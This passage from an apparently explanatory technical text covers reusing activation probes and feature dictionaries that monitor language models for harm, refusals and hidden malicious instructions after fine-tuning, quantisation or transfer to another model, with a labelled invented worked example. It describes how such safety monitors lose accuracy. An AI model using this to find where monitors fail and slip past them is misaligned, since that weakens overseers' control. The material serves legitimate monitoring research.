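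Sibling checkpoints can behave differently, for example in which requests they refuse. A probe that predicts the chat model's refusals therefore needs new labels from that model's own answers. Refitting it on the old labels would train it to predict the original checkpoint's refusals.

### Moving dictionaries and using stand-ins

A map between models can also be used to transfer a dictionary. If $h_B \approx M h_A + c$, a feature that adds the direction $d$ in the first model should add $Md$ in the second. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) used such affine maps to transfer dictionary weights between models of different sizes. Starting from a dictionary transferred from a small model could halve the compute needed to fit one on a larger model. Features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text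 structure, so an average score for the whole dictionary could again mislead.

Using the moved dictionary only as a starting point is sensible, because further fitting can restore directions that the map has shrunk. Transfer between siblings is easier, and the Mistral refit worked without any map.

When a developer doesn't release a model's weights, outsiders can't fit a tool on that model. They might instead study an open model and hope that the findings apply to the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this with eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared the models' confidence in the answer, then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and compared how much the confidence changed. For a typical pair of an open and a closed model, one model's confidence accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the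 other's. The figure was only 40 per cent for the changes in confidence, which suggests that two models can both be confident of "yes" while relying on different sentences.

Even the 67 per cent arises partly because both models often answer correctly. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o, the figure was 66 per cent overall, but 42 and 35 per cent when the researchers grouped the questions by correct answer and analysed each group separately. The closest pair was Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters, with 96 per cent for confidence and 83 per cent for the effects of removal. Closely related models may therefore make better stand-ins, though this is a single pair.

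Similar attention patterns also did not guarantee that the same sentences mattered to both models. The patterns agreed closely between open models (a median of 90 per cent) but predicted less than 1 per cent of the variation in which sentences mattered. Before using an open base model to explain a closed sibling, a researcher can run the sentence-removal test, which requires only the probabilities that some developers provide with each answer.

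### A check before reuse

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning. A spot check may be enough after compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely, which lowered a frozen probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Among four monitors, drops of this size were most common for the one that detects personal information (57 per cent of all cases) and least common for the one that separates unsafe prompts from similar safe ones (8 per cent).

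The stage of training matters too. In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo 2, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose almost sixfold from the base model to the SFT model, but the input format also changed, from plain text to a chat template. When they reset the threshold before each later stage, DPO and the final stage each changed the rate by only about 5 per cent.

Suppose an operator has a harm probe with a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, and a developer then trains the model further on code. The operator collects 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts of the usual kind, and as many coding requests. None of these prompts were used to fit the tools. The baseline is a text-only classifier like the one Tsatsos used. The numbers in this table are invented.

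| Measurement | General prompts | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe on old model, AUC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Frozen probe on new model, AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Refitted probe on new model, AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Text-only classifier, AUC | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| False alarms on old model | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False alarms on new model, old threshold | 4.0% | 12.0% |

On general prompts, the probe still ranks well but raises four times as many false alarms. A new threshold is enough if the probe still catches an acceptable share of the harmful prompts at that threshold. If 30 per cent of harmless traffic is coding requests, the old threshold would flag 6.4 per cent of all harmless traffic ($0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 12$), compared with 1.1 per cent before the update.

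On coding requests, the frozen probe's score has dropped by 0.08 to 0.82, and a new threshold cannot restore that. The refitted probe scores 0.91, so the information is still there, and the operator should refit the probe or, if there are no labels, try realigning it. If the refitted probe had also scored 0.82, harmfulness would have become harder to read at that layer and position, and the next step would be to try other layers or earlier tokens. If the old probe had scored only 0.82 on coding requests in the old model, it would have worked poorly on code even before the update, and the remedy would be to add coding examples to its training data.

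Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline shows whether reading activations is worth the effort. With 200 harmful prompts, an AUC of about 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.02, so on coding requests the frozen probe is indistinguishable from the text-only classifier, which needs no refitting when the model changes. In real experiments, sometimes the probes do better and sometimes the text classifiers do. On one set of harmful requests, Alpman and Altun's transferred probes reached 0.95 and two text classifiers reached 0.76. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with malicious instructions hidden in them, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84, while probes trained on short texts reached only 0.72 to 0.76.

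The threshold also has to be set on harmless prompts similar to those the probe will be used on. Alpman and Altun set thresholds for 5 per cent false alarms on one dataset, but transferred probes then flagged 31 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest. Probes fitted on the new model flagged 27 per cent, so refitting would have helped little. When they set the threshold on half of the XSTest safe prompts, the false-alarm rate on the other half was 5 per cent.

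An operator without labels can at least count the probe's alarms on stored harmless prompts. Across 156 comparisons at different layers, Shire and Kim found that this count detected 94 per cent of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly flagged no such change in 89 per cent of the others. A rule based on AUC detected only 2 per cent of the cases with such a change. The count doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, so it cannot replace the AUC comparison when labels are available.

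For a dictionary, the operator can make the same comparison using the features that matter for the concept. The AUC of the best single feature could replace the probe's AUC, and checking how well the dictionary reconstructs the concept's direction would reveal a loss like the one in Gemma's refusal direction. The operator should choose the feature on separate examples, because picking the best of thousands of features on the test prompts would make almost any dictionary look good.
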